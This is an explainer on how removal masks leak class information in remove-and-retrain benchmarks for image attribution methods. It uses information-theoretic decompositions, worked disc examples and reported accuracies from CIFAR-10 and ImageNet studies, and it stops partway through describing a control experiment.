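# How removal masks leak the class in remove-and-retrain tests of attribution methods

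## How remove-and-retrain scores an attribution method

Remove-and-retrain (ROAR) is a benchmark for attribution methods, which score each pixel of an image by its importance to a neural network's prediction. The test deletes the pixels that a method scores highest, trains a new network on the damaged images and measures how far accuracy falls. A large fall counts in the method's favour, because a network that has lost the real evidence for a class should do badly. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues introduced the test in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018), and *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2026) still describes it as widely used.

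Sometimes accuracy hardly falls. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, ran the test on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They removed the half of each image's pixels that one attribution method ranked highest and filled the gaps with a constant colour. The retrained network still classified 75% of the test images correctly, against 84.5% for a network trained and tested on whole images. Accuracy was already 75% with only the top tenth removed, so removing the next 40% of the pixels did not lower it further.

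Suppose one such photograph shows a dog, and the new network still classifies it correctly with the half of its pixels ranked most important painted over. If the attribution method picked the pixels that matter, the painted area may be roughly the shape of a dog, and the network could be recognizing the class from that outline. Under ROAR, however, the correct classification counts as evidence that the method picked pixels that did not matter.

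### From importance scores to a mask

An attribution map assigns one number to each pixel of an image. The simplest map is the gradient of the class score, which measures how much a tiny change in each pixel would change that score. Its known weakness is saturation. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a one-variable function that rises from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat afterwards. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, even though the input is the reason the output is 1 and not 0.

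Their remedy, Integrated Gradients (IG), adds up the gradients along a straight line from a neutral baseline image $b$, usually all black, to the actual image $x$:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - b_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(b+\alpha(x-b))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

In the one-variable example, the slope is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the rest, so IG gives $2 \times \tfrac12 = 1$, the whole change in the output. In general, the scores of all pixels sum to the change in the output, $F(x)-F(b)$. IG remains the most widely used method of its family, according to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of the field.

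Guided Backpropagation (GB), from *Striving for Simplicity* (2014), changes how the gradient passes back through each ReLU, a unit that outputs zero for negative inputs. Ordinary backpropagation sets the gradient to zero wherever the unit's input was negative. GB also sets it to zero wherever the gradient itself is negative.

Three other variants use a base method such as IG or GB. Each variant adds random noise to many copies of the image and computes a map for each copy.

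- SmoothGrad (SG) takes the average of the maps. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, proposed it because raw gradients fluctuate sharply between images that look identical to a person.
- SmoothGrad-Squared (SQ) squares every score before averaging. Nobody had published it as a method before Hooker and colleagues tested it, though it was the default in the SmoothGrad code.
- VarGrad (Var) takes the variance of the scores across the noisy copies, as defined in *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018).

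These differences can change a pixel's rank substantially. Suppose a pixel scores $+2$ on half the copies and $-2$ on the other half. SG gives it 0 and ranks it low, while SQ and Var both give it 4. The mean of the squares equals the variance plus the square of the mean, so SQ and Var are nearly equal when the mean is small, as Hooker and colleagues observed it is for many images. Below, IG-SG stands for SmoothGrad applied to IG, GB-Var for VarGrad applied to GB, and so on. Together with IG and GB themselves, these are the eight methods that Rong and colleagues compare.

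ROAR uses only the order of the scores. It sorts the pixels, picks a number $k$ and marks the top $k$ with a 1 and the rest with a 0. The result is the mask $M$. For a nine-pixel image and $k=3$:

$$\begin{pmatrix}0.1&0.2&0.0\\0.3&0.9&0.7\\0.1&0.8&0.2\end{pmatrix}\;\longrightarrow\; M=\begin{pmatrix}0&0&0\\0&1&1\\0&1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

It no longer matters whether the centre pixel scored 0.9 or 900. The sign of a score still matters, because a pixel with a strongly negative score goes to the bottom of the ranking, below pixels with no influence.

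### The procedure

1. Train a network on the original images.
2. Compute an attribution map for every image, in the training set and in the test set. In the pseudocode of Song and colleagues, the map explains the class that the network predicts, whatever the true label.
3. Choose a share of pixels to remove, and turn each map into a mask that marks that share.
4. Fill the marked pixels with a constant. With zero as the constant, the new image is $x' = (1-M)\odot x$, where $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. Hooker and colleagues used the mean of each colour channel.
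5. Train a new network of the same architecture, from random initial weights, on the damaged training images and their original labels.
6. Measure its accuracy on the damaged test images.
7. Go back to step 3 with a different share.

Each attribution method gets a curve of accuracy against the share of the input removed, and a lower curve means a better score.

### Why a new network

Step 5 takes the most computation, and earlier tests did not include it. In *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015) replaced nine-by-nine-pixel blocks with random colours, starting with the most relevant block, and tracked the unchanged network's class score. After a hundred blocks, they had replaced about 16% of the image.

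A network may fail on an image with pixels removed simply because it has never seen anything like it. Sundararajan and colleagues raised this problem in 2017 and, because of it, argued from axioms instead of using empirical tests. Hooker and colleagues kept the empirical approach and measured the problem. They removed a random 90% of the pixels from the images in ImageNet, a standard collection of more than a million labelled photographs. The accuracy of a network trained on whole images dropped from 76.68% to 0.5%, while a network trained on the damaged images reached 63.53%. So the damaged images still contained most of the class information, and most of the first network's drop in accuracy came from unfamiliar input.

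They also built an artificial dataset in which the informative features are known. Each data point has sixteen features, all containing shared noise, and four of them also depend on a hidden number whose sign is the label. The worst possible attribution ranks the twelve uninformative features highest. Without retraining, a linear model lost accuracy soon after removal of those features began, so the worst ranking looked decent. The model had probably used those features to subtract the noise, which it could no longer do properly once constants replaced them. With retraining, accuracy stayed level until 75% of the features were gone, when the four informative ones began to be removed.

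Retraining takes computing time, and it also means that the network being tested is no longer the one the attribution method explained. Hooker and colleagues defend the scheme by going through the possible outcomes. If accuracy falls, the deleted inputs were very likely informative. If it does not fall, either the model did not use those inputs or other inputs carry the same information. Such redundancy should show up as a sudden drop in accuracy when some larger share of the inputs is deleted.

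This account is reasonable about the information deletion can remove, but it omits the information deletion can add. A new network learns to treat the fill colour as uninformative only if the fill is uninformative, but the location of the fill depends on the image, the first network and the class that network predicted.

### What Hooker and colleagues found

Hooker and colleagues ran the experiment on ImageNet, Birdsnap (about 50,000 photographs of birds) and Food-101 (about 101,000 photographs of dishes). For each dataset, they ranked pixels in 18 ways and selected five shares of the top-ranked pixels, from 10% to 90%. They made one version with those pixels deleted and another with only those pixels kept, which gave 540 modified datasets. They trained five ResNet-50 networks on each, for a total of 2,700 training runs.

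Two controls don't use the network: a random ranking, and a Sobel filter, which ranks pixels by how strongly they resemble an edge. Any method that uses the network's weights should beat both. These are the accuracies, in per cent, after removing the top 90% of pixels; lower is better.

| Ranking | ImageNet | Birdsnap | Food-101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 76.68 | 66.65 | 84.54 |
| Random | 63.53 | 38.12 | 68.37 |
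| Sobel filter | 65.94 | 44.33 | 69.58 |
| Gradient | 66.75 | 56.08 | 78.36 |
| IG | 68.20 | 60.30 | 80.87 |
| GB | 70.38 | 59.76 | 75.69 |
| IG-SG | 69.77 | 64.54 | 82.90 |
| GB-SG | 64.93 | 47.71 | 69.19 |
| IG-SQ | 29.41 | 14.93 | 27.81 |
| GB-SQ | 15.53 | 5.21 | 24.95 |
| IG-Var | 25.25 | 16.43 | 25.15 |
| GB-Var | 14.93 | 5.20 | 23.88 |

The main result was that the common methods did no better than random removal, and did clearly worse at 90% removal. SmoothGrad did not improve IG despite the extra computation, but SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad beat every other method by a wide margin. Hooker and colleagues noticed that these two tend to remove whole objects, while the others remove pixels scattered over the image, and left the reason to future work.

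They write that the base methods lost to random removal at every share, but in their figures, GB lowered accuracy slightly more than random removal did on all three datasets when 10% was removed (72.29% against 72.65% on ImageNet). GB-SG also beat random removal at the smaller shares. The general pattern still holds, and it is odd, because a method with no information about the network should score close to random. If accuracy stays well above the random level on three datasets, either the method must be avoiding the useful pixels or something other than the surviving pixels must be holding accuracy up. In the most extreme case, IG-SG on Birdsnap, the new networks averaged 66.65% with half of every image deleted, exactly the same as with whole images.

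When Hooker and colleagues squared the scores of a single map, with no noisy copies, every base method improved and did slightly better than random. Squaring ranks pixels by the size of their influence and ignores its direction, so the improvement suggests that signed rankings had left many influential pixels in place. This explains part of the success of SQ and Var, but the gain was far too small to explain all of it.

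### The two removal orders

ROAR deletes the highest-ranked pixels first, an order that Samek and colleagues called most relevant first (MoRF). The reverse order, least relevant first (LeRF), deletes the lowest-ranked pixels first. *Evaluating Input Perturbation Methods for Interpreting CNNs and Saliency Map Comparison* (2021) describes both. MoRF fills the pixels marked 1 in the mask and keeps those marked 0, and LeRF does the opposite.

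A good method leads to low accuracy under MoRF, because the evidence is removed early, and high accuracy under LeRF, because only irrelevant features are removed at first. Hooker and colleagues also ran the LeRF version, which they called keep-and-retrain, and found that it separated the methods much less sharply than ROAR did.

### Entropy and mutual information

To say how much of a score comes from the surviving pixels and how much from the mask, one needs a unit for "how much the image tells about the class". Information theory supplies it. The entropy of a random quantity $X$ is the average uncertainty about its value:

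$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x)$$

A fair coin flip has an entropy of 1 bit, and a flip of a two-headed coin has an entropy of 0. A choice among ten equally likely classes has an entropy of $\log_2 10$, or about 3.3 bits. Conditional entropy, $H(X\mid Y)$, is the average uncertainty about $X$ that remains once $Y$ is known.

Mutual information is the reduction in uncertainty about one quantity from knowing another, and it comes out the same whichever of the two is known:

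$$I(A;B) = H(B) - H(B\mid A)$$

The mutual information $I(x';C)$ is the number of bits about the class $C$ that the filled-in image $x'$ contains, from whatever source. Rong and colleagues use it as a stand-in for the accuracy of a retrained network, since more information about the class almost always permits higher accuracy.

Conditional mutual information asks what $A$ adds about $B$ for someone who already knows $Z$:

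$$I(A;B\mid Z) = H(B\mid Z) - H(B\mid A,Z)$$

Suppose someone tosses a fair coin $B$, writes the result on a slip of paper $A$ and makes a photocopy $Z$. The slip gives one full bit of information about the coin, so $I(A;B)=1$. It adds no information for a person who already has the photocopy, so $I(A;B\mid Z)=0$. Conditioning can also increase the information. Suppose instead that $Z$ is a second fair coin and the slip records only whether the two coins match. The slip alone gives no information about $B$, so $I(A;B)=0$, but a person who has seen $Z$ can work out $B$ from the slip, so $I(A;B\mid Z)=1$.

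## How the shape of a mask can tell a network the class

Together, the filled-in image $x'$ and the mask $M$ contain the same amount of information about the class $C$ whichever we look at first. This lets us separate what the mask's outline contributes from what the pixels contribute.

Looking at the mask first and the image second gives

$$\begin{aligned}I(C;M)+I(C;x'\mid M)&=[H(C)-H(C\mid M)]+[H(C\mid M)-H(C\mid x',M)]\\&=H(C)-H(C\mid x',M)\end{aligned}$$

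Looking at the image first gives

$$\begin{aligned}I(C;x')+I(C;M\mid x')&=[H(C)-H(C\mid x')]+[H(C\mid x')-H(C\mid x',M)]\\&=H(C)-H(C\mid x',M)\end{aligned}$$

Both end at the same quantity, so the two left-hand sides are equal. Moving one term across produces the identity on which Rong and colleagues build their analysis:

$$\underbrace{I(x';C)}_{\text{Evaluation Outcome}}=\underbrace{I(C;x'\mid M)}_{\text{Feature Information}}+\underbrace{I(C;M)}_{\text{Mask Information}}-\underbrace{I(C;M\mid x')}_{\text{Mitigator}}$$

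The identity holds for any attribution method, fill or removal order. The Evaluation Outcome is the class information in the filled-in image, which limits how accurate a retrained network can be. Feature Information is the class information the image adds once the mask is known, which is what Rong and colleagues want the test to measure. Mask Information is the class information in the mask's outline alone. The Mitigator is the class information the mask would add once the filled-in image is known. If the fill hides the outline well, the Mitigator is large and cancels the Mask Information.

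By their definition, class information leakage occurs when the Mask Information is larger than the Mitigator. The Evaluation Outcome then exceeds the Feature Information by the Mask Information minus the Mitigator.

The identity suggests either hiding the outline, which raises the Mitigator, or using masks that have little to do with the class. Rong and colleagues hide the outline. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) chooses the second option and argues that the Evaluation Outcome approaches the Feature Information as the Mask Information shrinks. Strictly, the Mitigator must also be small, because an outline that on its own reveals nothing about the class can still reveal it in combination with the image.

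### Why a visible fill leaves the Mitigator at zero

If the test paints removed pixels in a colour that no photograph contains, anyone can recover the mask by marking every pixel of that colour. The unmarked pixels are the surviving values. Rong and colleagues call such a fill an invertible imputation. Formally, $M=g(x')$ for some function $g$, so knowing the image $x'$ leaves no uncertainty about the mask $M$, and $H(M\mid x')=0$.

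The proof takes one line. Mutual information cannot be negative, and it cannot exceed the uncertainty that there is to remove:

$$0\le I(C;M\mid x')=H(M\mid x')-H(M\mid C,x')\le H(M\mid x')=0$$

So the Mitigator is zero, and the identity shrinks to

$$I(x';C)=I(C;x'\mid M)+I(C;M)$$

Feature Information also cannot be negative, so the Evaluation Outcome is at least as large as the Mask Information. A retrained network can therefore, in principle, do as well as one that sees only the shapes of the masks, however thoroughly the test removes the evidence.

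With real fills, the mask cannot always be recovered exactly from the filled image. If the fill is black, a black pixel in a night photograph looks like a removed one. The mean colour of a dataset causes less confusion, because a natural pixel rarely matches it in all three channels. Rong and colleagues found that a small network could identify the filled pixels almost without error.

The inequality above helps little when a network can recover almost all of the mask but not all of it. A CIFAR-10 image has 1,024 pixels. If the network misjudged 1% of them independently, $H(M\mid x')$ could reach $1024\times 0.081$, or about 83 bits. The class has only 3.3 bits of entropy, so the bound would not restrict the Mitigator. An informal argument works better: a few misjudged pixels scattered over the image seldom change a recognizable outline, so the complete mask would add little to what the image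 already shows.

### An object on the left or the right

Rong and colleagues illustrate the leak with a task in which a network must detect whether an object is on the left or right side of an image. For example, half the images might show a white disc on the left of a plain grey background, and half on the right. A perfect attribution method would mark the disc's pixels, and the test would then paint them black.

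The class starts with an entropy of 1 bit. The mask reveals the side and therefore the class, so the Mask Information is $1-0=1$ bit. This leaves nothing more to learn about the class, so the Feature Information is 0. The Mitigator is also 0 because the black spot is visible in the image. The Evaluation Outcome is therefore $0+1-0=1$ bit, and a retrained network that uses the black spot's position classifies every image correctly.

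With grey paint, every image would be blank, so the network could only guess and would be right 50% of the time. A perfect attribution should get this accuracy under MoRF (most relevant first). The black paint raises the accuracy to 100%, which is the worst possible score under MoRF.

The leak need not be total. Let every mask cover both places where a disc can be, so that no disc ever survives, and let a few leftover pixels of the mask fall on the disc's side in 90% of the images. The uncertainty that remains after seeing the mask is

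$$H_2(0.9)=-0.9\log_2 0.9-0.1\log_2 0.1\approx 0.47\text{ bits}$$

where $H_2$ is the entropy of a choice between two options. The Mask Information is $1-0.47=0.53$ bits, and the best strategy is to go with the leftover pixels, which gives 90% accuracy.

An attribution method can also miss the disc. Suppose the mask covers only one side of each image, and this is the disc's side in 90% of the images. In the other 10%, the disc stays visible.

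| Mask | Fill | Feature Information | Mask Information | Mitigator | Evaluation Outcome | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always covers the disc | Black | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 100% |
| Always covers the disc | Grey | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 50% |
| Covers both places, leftover pixels on the disc's side 90% of the time | Black | 0 | 0.53 | 0 | 0.53 | 90% |
| Covers one side, the disc's side 90% of the time | Black | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0 | 1 | 100% |
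| Covers one side, the disc's side 90% of the time | Grey | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 55% |

The last row shows a weakness in the decomposition. The Mitigator is larger than the Mask Information, and the Evaluation Outcome falls below the Feature Information. A network that sees a blank grey image can only guess the class, but a person who also had the mask would know that the disc lies under it. The Feature Information of 0.47 bits is therefore what the image adds for someone who already has the mask, while the image alone provides 0.10 bits about the class.

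The mismatch can also go the other way. Suppose the mask marks a single pixel of the disc and leaves the rest visible. The mask still reveals the side, so the Mask Information is 1 bit and the Feature Information is 0. The definition above counts this as a full bit of leakage, although a network would reach 100% from the visible part of the disc alone. The inequality between Mask Information and Mitigator therefore detects an overlap between the mask and the image. Whether that overlap has inflated the score depends on how well a network could have predicted the class from the surviving pixels without any outline, and the identity has no term for that.

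### From bits to accuracy

ROAR reports accuracies, and nobody can compute the mutual information of a whole image dataset at reasonable cost. Rong and colleagues connect the two with a pair of bounds for two equally likely classes:

$$\frac{I(x';C)+1}{2}\;\le\;\text{best accuracy}\;\le\;H_2^{-1}\big(1-I(x';C)\big)$$

The inverse $H_2^{-1}$ returns the probability between ½ and 1 whose binary entropy is the given number.

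For any one filled-in image, let $a$ be the probability of the more likely class. This is also the chance that the best guess is right, and the image supplies $1-H_2(a)$ bits. Averaged over all images, $a$ becomes the best accuracy and $1-H_2(a)$ becomes the mutual information. As a function of $a$, the curve $1-H_2(a)$ rises from 0 at $a=\tfrac12$ to 1 at $a=1$ and bends upwards. Two consequences follow:

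- The average of an upward-bending function is at least its value at the average, so $I\ge 1-H_2(\text{accuracy})$. Solving for the accuracy gives the upper bound.
- The curve lies below the straight line between its endpoints, so $1-H_2(a)\le 2a-1$ for every image. Averaging gives $I\le 2\times\text{accuracy}-1$, which is the lower bound.

In the example, the best possible accuracy is 100% when the mask carries 1 bit of information about the class and 50% when it carries none. With 0.53 bits, it can be anywhere from 77% to 90%. The leftover-pixel masks reach the top of that range because the best guess has the same 10% chance of being wrong for every image. The last row of the table has 0.10 bits, which allows 55% to 68%. Its accuracy is 55%, the bottom of the range, because the masks identify the class with certainty for a tenth of the images and give no information about it for the rest.

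Images that carry more information about the class can therefore yield lower accuracy. An average of 0.60 bits per image allows 80% accuracy if the information is concentrated in 60% of the images, while 0.53 bits spread evenly allows 90%. If two attribution methods have similar accuracies in a retraining test, the one with the higher accuracy may not be the one that leaves more information in its images.

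The bounds also assume an ideal classifier, whereas a trained network may overlook clues that are present. They cover only two classes, while CIFAR-10 has ten and ImageNet a thousand. Rong and colleagues mention more general bounds, but these are so loose that in the two-class case they permit accuracies above 100%. Estimating accuracy from bits on real datasets is therefore a sensible rule of thumb without a tight guarantee.

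### The direction of the error

A mask outline that reveals the class can only help a retrained network, so the leak raises accuracy under both removal orders. This makes an attribution method look worse under MoRF and better under LeRF (least relevant first). The identity has the same form for both orders, except that the retained pixels are the low-ranked ones under MoRF and the high-ranked ones under LeRF.

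The disc images show what this does to a comparison. Let the mask mark exactly one half of each image. One attribution method marks the disc's half, another a random half, and a third always the empty half. The best accuracies are:

| Half marked as important | MoRF, black fill | MoRF, grey fill | LeRF, black fill | LeRF, grey fill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The disc's half | 100% | 50% | 100% | 100% |
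| A random half | 100% | 75% | 100% | 75% |
| The empty half | 100% | 100% | 100% | 50% |

With grey fill, both orders rank the three methods correctly. With black fill, all three tie, because the network can infer that a disc it can't see is under the black half. Under MoRF, this hurts the best method most, because its accuracy should have been 50%. Under LeRF, the best method already has the highest possible accuracy, and the worst method gains most. A good method also gains under LeRF if the pixels it keeps are not enough to identify the class, because their outline then adds to its score. This may happen when the test keeps only the top few per cent of pixels.

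Rong and colleagues construct a fake attribution map to show how much a mask's shape can reveal about the class. The map starts masking pixels at the top for an image of class zero and at the bottom for an image of class one. A retrained network can then identify the class just by checking which edge of the image has the fill colour. Under LeRF, the fake map earns the best possible score at every removal level below 100%, although it contains no information about which parts of an image matter. Under MoRF, the same map would earn the worst possible score, which it deserves for being uninformative, but it would get that score because its masks reveal the class.

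### Where the class information comes from

Making the fake map requires the class label, because the class determines which edge to use. Real masks can pick up class information in several ways, some of which can do more damage than others.

In the simplest case, the outline of the mask shows what is in the image. The Sobel filter finds edges without using a network or a class label, but its mask for a photograph of a bicycle will still look like a bicycle. This could explain why Hooker and colleagues found higher accuracy after removing 90% of pixels by Sobel ranking than after removing 90% at random, though the remaining pixels may also have been more useful.

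A mask's shape can also reveal the class the network predicts. Most attribution methods explain one chosen class, and a map for "dog" generally differs from a map for "cat" on the same photograph. If the chosen class is the predicted one, the mask's outline can reveal the prediction, even if a person sees no recognizable shape in it. According to *Have We Learned to Explain?* (2021), a model trained to select informative features can learn to encode its prediction in which features it selects, so the network that receives the selection can recover the prediction without using the features' values.

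If an evaluator computes each attribution map for the true label, the mask's outline can reveal that label even when the photograph is too unclear for anyone to tell what it shows.

Only this last source can put more class information into the filled-in image than the original contained. The reason is a theorem called the data processing inequality: processing data cannot add information about the thing that the data describe. Suppose the mask depends only on the image $x$ and a network that is already trained, perhaps with some independent random noise. Someone who has the image then learns nothing more about the class from the mask, so $I(C;M\mid x)=0$. The two-way split from the start of the section gives

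$$I(C;M)\le I(C;x,M)=I(C;x)+I(C;M\mid x)=I(C;x)$$

The filled-in image $x'$ is made from $x$ and $M$, so the same limit applies to it: $I(C;x')\le I(C;x)$. The limit holds for predicted-class maps because the prediction is computed from the image. When the map depends on the true label, $I(C;M\mid x)$ can be positive, and the limit rises to $I(C;x)+I(C;M\mid x)$.

If two classes are equally likely and each photograph is so blurred that even an ideal classifier can be only 90% sure of its class, the photographs contain 0.53 bits about the class. Outlines from a top-or-bottom map that follows a prediction then contain at most 0.53 bits and allow at most 90% accuracy, whereas outlines from a map that follows the true label contain 1 bit and allow 100%. Similarly, *Don't be fooled* (Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath, 2023) proves that selected features can predict the label better than the whole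 input does if the selection used the true label, but not, on average, if it used only the input.

An accuracy above the whole-image figure would therefore suggest, but not prove, that labels have entered the masks. The theorem limits information, and real networks never use all of it. A retrained network might do slightly better than the first network by combining the first network's prediction, inferred from the mask's outline, with information from the pixels.

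### Which class ROAR and ROAD explain

The ROAR pseudocode of Song and colleagues uses the predicted class for both training and test images. Rong and colleagues describe each attribution as an explanation "for the prediction" and write the mask as $M=e_k(f,x)$, a function of the network and the image but not the label. This applies to their version of ROAR and to ROAD (remove and debias), their test without retraining. Hooker and colleagues define their maps for an "output activation of interest", which could mean either the predicted class or the true one.

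The data processing inequality caps the leak on test images when masks are computed for the predicted class, but not when they are computed for the true label. With true labels, a retraining test could raise or lower a method's score because of information that no classifier could have found in the photographs. Removal tests use both conventions, so readers cannot tell how large the possible leak is unless an evaluation states which one it used.

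Even when the masks are based on predicted classes, labels can enter the masks of the training images. The first network learned from those images and their labels, and a large network often fits its training set almost perfectly, so its predictions can match the labels even on photographs it would otherwise have misclassified. It has no such help on test images, and the first network of Rong and colleagues was right on 84.5% of the CIFAR-10 test set. Suppose, for illustration, that it was right on 99% of the training images and that the mask outlines revealed its predictions perfectly. The new network would then learn to rely on the outline, which would indicate the correct class for 99% of the training images but only 84.5% of the test images.

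This mismatch has two effects. First, outlines that reveal only the prediction can raise test accuracy to the first network's test accuracy but no further, so the reported score stays within the limit. Second, the new network may learn to neglect the surviving pixels because the outline predicted the class so well in training. Its test accuracy could then be lower than that of a network that had learned to use both, and the size of the gap would depend on how closely the first network fitted its training data, not on the quality of the attribution.

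ROAD avoids the mismatch because it trains no second network, so no network can learn which outlines go with which class. Its implementation in Quantus, a software library of tests for explanations, measures the original model's accuracy on the test set as it replaces pixels. The original network may still respond to an outline that resembles an object it was trained to recognize, but it was never trained to infer the class from a mask.

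### Clues in the surviving pixels

*Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme* (Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, 2025) offers a rival explanation for why accuracy stays high under ROAR, based on the sign of the scores. ROAR leaves pixels with strongly negative scores in place, and these often contain evidence that two classes share.

Suppose a dataset has ten equally common classes, two of which are cars and trucks. Wheels are visible in every car image, in half of the truck images and nowhere else. Before removal, one in three images with wheels shows a truck. Suppose also that wheels count in favour of "car" and against "truck". They then get high scores in car images, where ROAR removes them, and negative scores in truck images, where they stay. After removal, every image with wheels shows a truck. The information wheels give about whether an image shows a truck has risen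 from about 0.06 to 0.19 bits. Cai and colleagues prove that such an increase always occurs when two classes share a feature and removal deletes it from every image of one of them.

The mechanism overlaps with the leak through outlines, because in both the removal step depends on the class and the retrained network picks up that dependence. In the wheel example, however, the clue is in the ordinary pixels that survive removal. A fill that hid every outline perfectly would leave the clue in place, because the cars would still have no wheels.

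To support their account, Cai and colleagues rank pixels by the absolute value of their scores. In the case they illustrate, which uses Integrated Gradients with 90% of the pixels removed, this took accuracy 6% below random removal. With signed scores, accuracy fell less than under random removal for all three methods they tested. This fits the large drops that Hooker and colleagues found for SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which also ignore signs. These results don't fit easily with the simple explanation that object-shaped holes reveal the class, because methods that remove whole objects should then leave the clearest outlines and keep accuracy high.

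However, the comparison does not rule out a leak. Changing the ranking changes both the outlines and the remaining pixels, and at 90% removal the removed area is far larger than most objects, so it may no longer follow their shape. Measuring the outline's effect separately requires training a network on masks alone.

### Whether the outline is fair evidence

One can object that the mask's shape is not a confounder. If the map explains the predicted class, any information about the class in the outline comes from the image, as the data processing inequality guarantees for test images. A dog-shaped hole shows that the photograph contained a dog. On this view, if a network recognizes the dog from the hole, the removal left class information in the image, and the high accuracy in ROAR is correct.

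ROAR does measure how much class information the filled-in image contains, but using that measurement to grade the attribution method is a problem. The test is meant to find out whether the deleted pixel values mattered, and the hole exists only because the method found them. In the disc example, the same perfect mask leads to 100% accuracy with black paint and 50% with grey. The attribution, the photographs and the first network are identical in the two cases, so the 's change from the worst possible grade to the best possible is due only to the paint colour.

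Using the same fill for every method would cancel the error in the ranking if every method's mask outlines were equally informative about the class. But a method that traces the object closely is likely to produce more informative outlines than one that scatters its choices at random. Under MoRF, which removes the most relevant pixels first and scores a method by how far accuracy falls, the class information in those outlines can keep accuracy high and so penalize the method that did the better job.

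The outline deserves credit when an attribution map is meant for a person to look at, because a clear silhouette may help them understand the prediction. A benchmark for that purpose would reward informative outlines, whereas ROAR penalizes them. LeRF rewards them, but it would also give the top-or-bottom map a perfect score, even if that map followed the network's prediction and all its class information came from the image. Taking the class information from the image is therefore not enough to make the score a fair measure of whether the map found the pixels that matter.

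## How much class information real masks carry

The disc images were invented, and real masks might contain far less information about the class. Rong and colleagues checked this on CIFAR-10. They measured how well a network can identify the class from masks alone, then tested whether a network can recover the mask from a filled-in image.

Both steps are needed, because a mask leaks the class only if its shape reveals the class and the fill leaves that shape visible. If both steps succeed, their results combine into a minimum accuracy. Suppose a function $g$ recovers the mask $M$ from the filled-in image $x'$, and a classifier $h$ guesses the class from the mask. Then $h(g(x'))$ is a classifier for filled-in images, and it is right exactly as often as $h$ is on masks:

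$$\text{best accuracy on } x' \;\ge\; \text{accuracy of } h \text{ on } M$$

This holds for any number of classes and needs no conversion from bits to accuracy.

### A classifier that sees only masks

For the first step, Rong and colleagues computed masks with each of the eight attribution methods, discarded the pixel values and trained a ResNet-18 on the binary masks alone. A ResNet is a convolutional network, which processes an image by sliding small filters across it. Accuracy reached almost 80% with IG-SG masks, compared with 84.5% for the same architecture on whole photographs and 10% for random guessing.

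A CIFAR-10 mask is in effect a black-and-white drawing of 32 by 32 pixels, so it has ample room for the 3.3 bits needed to name one of ten classes. Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, gives a minimum for how many of those bits the masks contain when a classifier errs at rate $e$:

$$I(C;M)\;\ge\;\log_2 10-H_2(e)-e\log_2 9$$

If we take "almost 80%" to be 79%, $e$ is 0.21 and the minimum is about 1.9 bits. The masks may carry more than this, since a better network might extract more class information from them.

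We can't tell from the accuracy whether the masks show the object's silhouette or encode the first network's prediction. If the mask-only network was right only on images that the first network had also classified correctly, it identified the class in about 93% of those images. Hooker and colleagues saw whole objects disappear mainly with SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, but the accuracy of almost 80% came from plain SmoothGrad masks. This suggests that silhouettes don't fully explain the result, though Hooker and colleagues were looking at larger photographs. Training a mask-only network on Sobel masks would help settle the question, because those masks come from an edge filter and can't encode the first network's prediction.

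### Recovering the mask from the filled-in image

Rong and colleagues used a stricter check than marking every pixel that has the fill colour. They trained a network of three convolutional layers to label each pixel as original or filled in. Its error rate was almost zero when the fill was the dataset's mean colour. They tested it on masks of randomly chosen pixels rather than attribution masks, but this should matter little here, because a constant colour makes a filled-in pixel recognisable wherever it is.

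Rong and colleagues ran the two networks separately. Passing the recovered masks to the mask-only classifier would measure the minimum accuracy directly, including the effect of misjudged pixels. There are so few of these pixels that the result would probably be close to the mask-only accuracy.

### Comparison with ROAR's own accuracies

These are the accuracies of the networks that Rong and colleagues retrained under ROAR, with IG-SG choosing the pixels in MoRF order:

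| Pixels removed | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 74.9% | 75.4% | 75.6% | 75.2% | 75.0% | 73.7% | 65.2% |

Each figure is an average of five runs, with a standard deviation below one percentage point. The mask-only curve must start and end at 10%, because a mask that marks no pixels, or all of them, is the same for every image. In between, it peaks at almost 80%, while ROAR's accuracy never exceeded 75.6% at the shares in the table. So at the peak, a network given both the outline and the surviving pixels did worse than one given only the outline.

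An ideal classifier could not do worse with more information, so the retrained network must have failed to use some of it. The outline may be harder to learn when it is mixed with pixel values. An accuracy of 75% is still no evidence that IG-SG missed the important pixels, because the outlines alone could account for all of that accuracy. The comparison is less clear at 90% removal, because the mask-only accuracy may also be well below its peak.

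Rong and colleagues' test does not establish their further conclusion that the pixel values "do not play an important role in the evaluation". When Hooker and colleagues removed ImageNet pixels at random, the mask outlines had nothing to do with the class, yet retrained networks kept most of their accuracy. The surviving pixels of a CIFAR-10 image may also be enough for high accuracy. If so, either the pixels or the outlines might give the retrained network enough class information, and its accuracy does not show which it used. The flat stretch between 10% and 50% fits both explanations, because accuracy would also stay level if the remaining pixels repeated what the removed ones showed.

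Later work has treated the question as settled. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) says the retrained network learns to rely on the mask. This is plausible, but the two-step test did not measure it. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) extends the concern to standard insertion and deletion tests. Those tests usually use the original network without retraining it, so the mask-only result does not apply to them directly.

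### A control for reliance on the outline

An experimenter can test whether a network retrained in ROAR relies on the mask's outline or on the photograph by giving each test photograph a mask computed for a different image. One copy of a dog photograph gets the mask of another dog, and a second copy gets the mask of a truck, with the same number of pixels removed from both.

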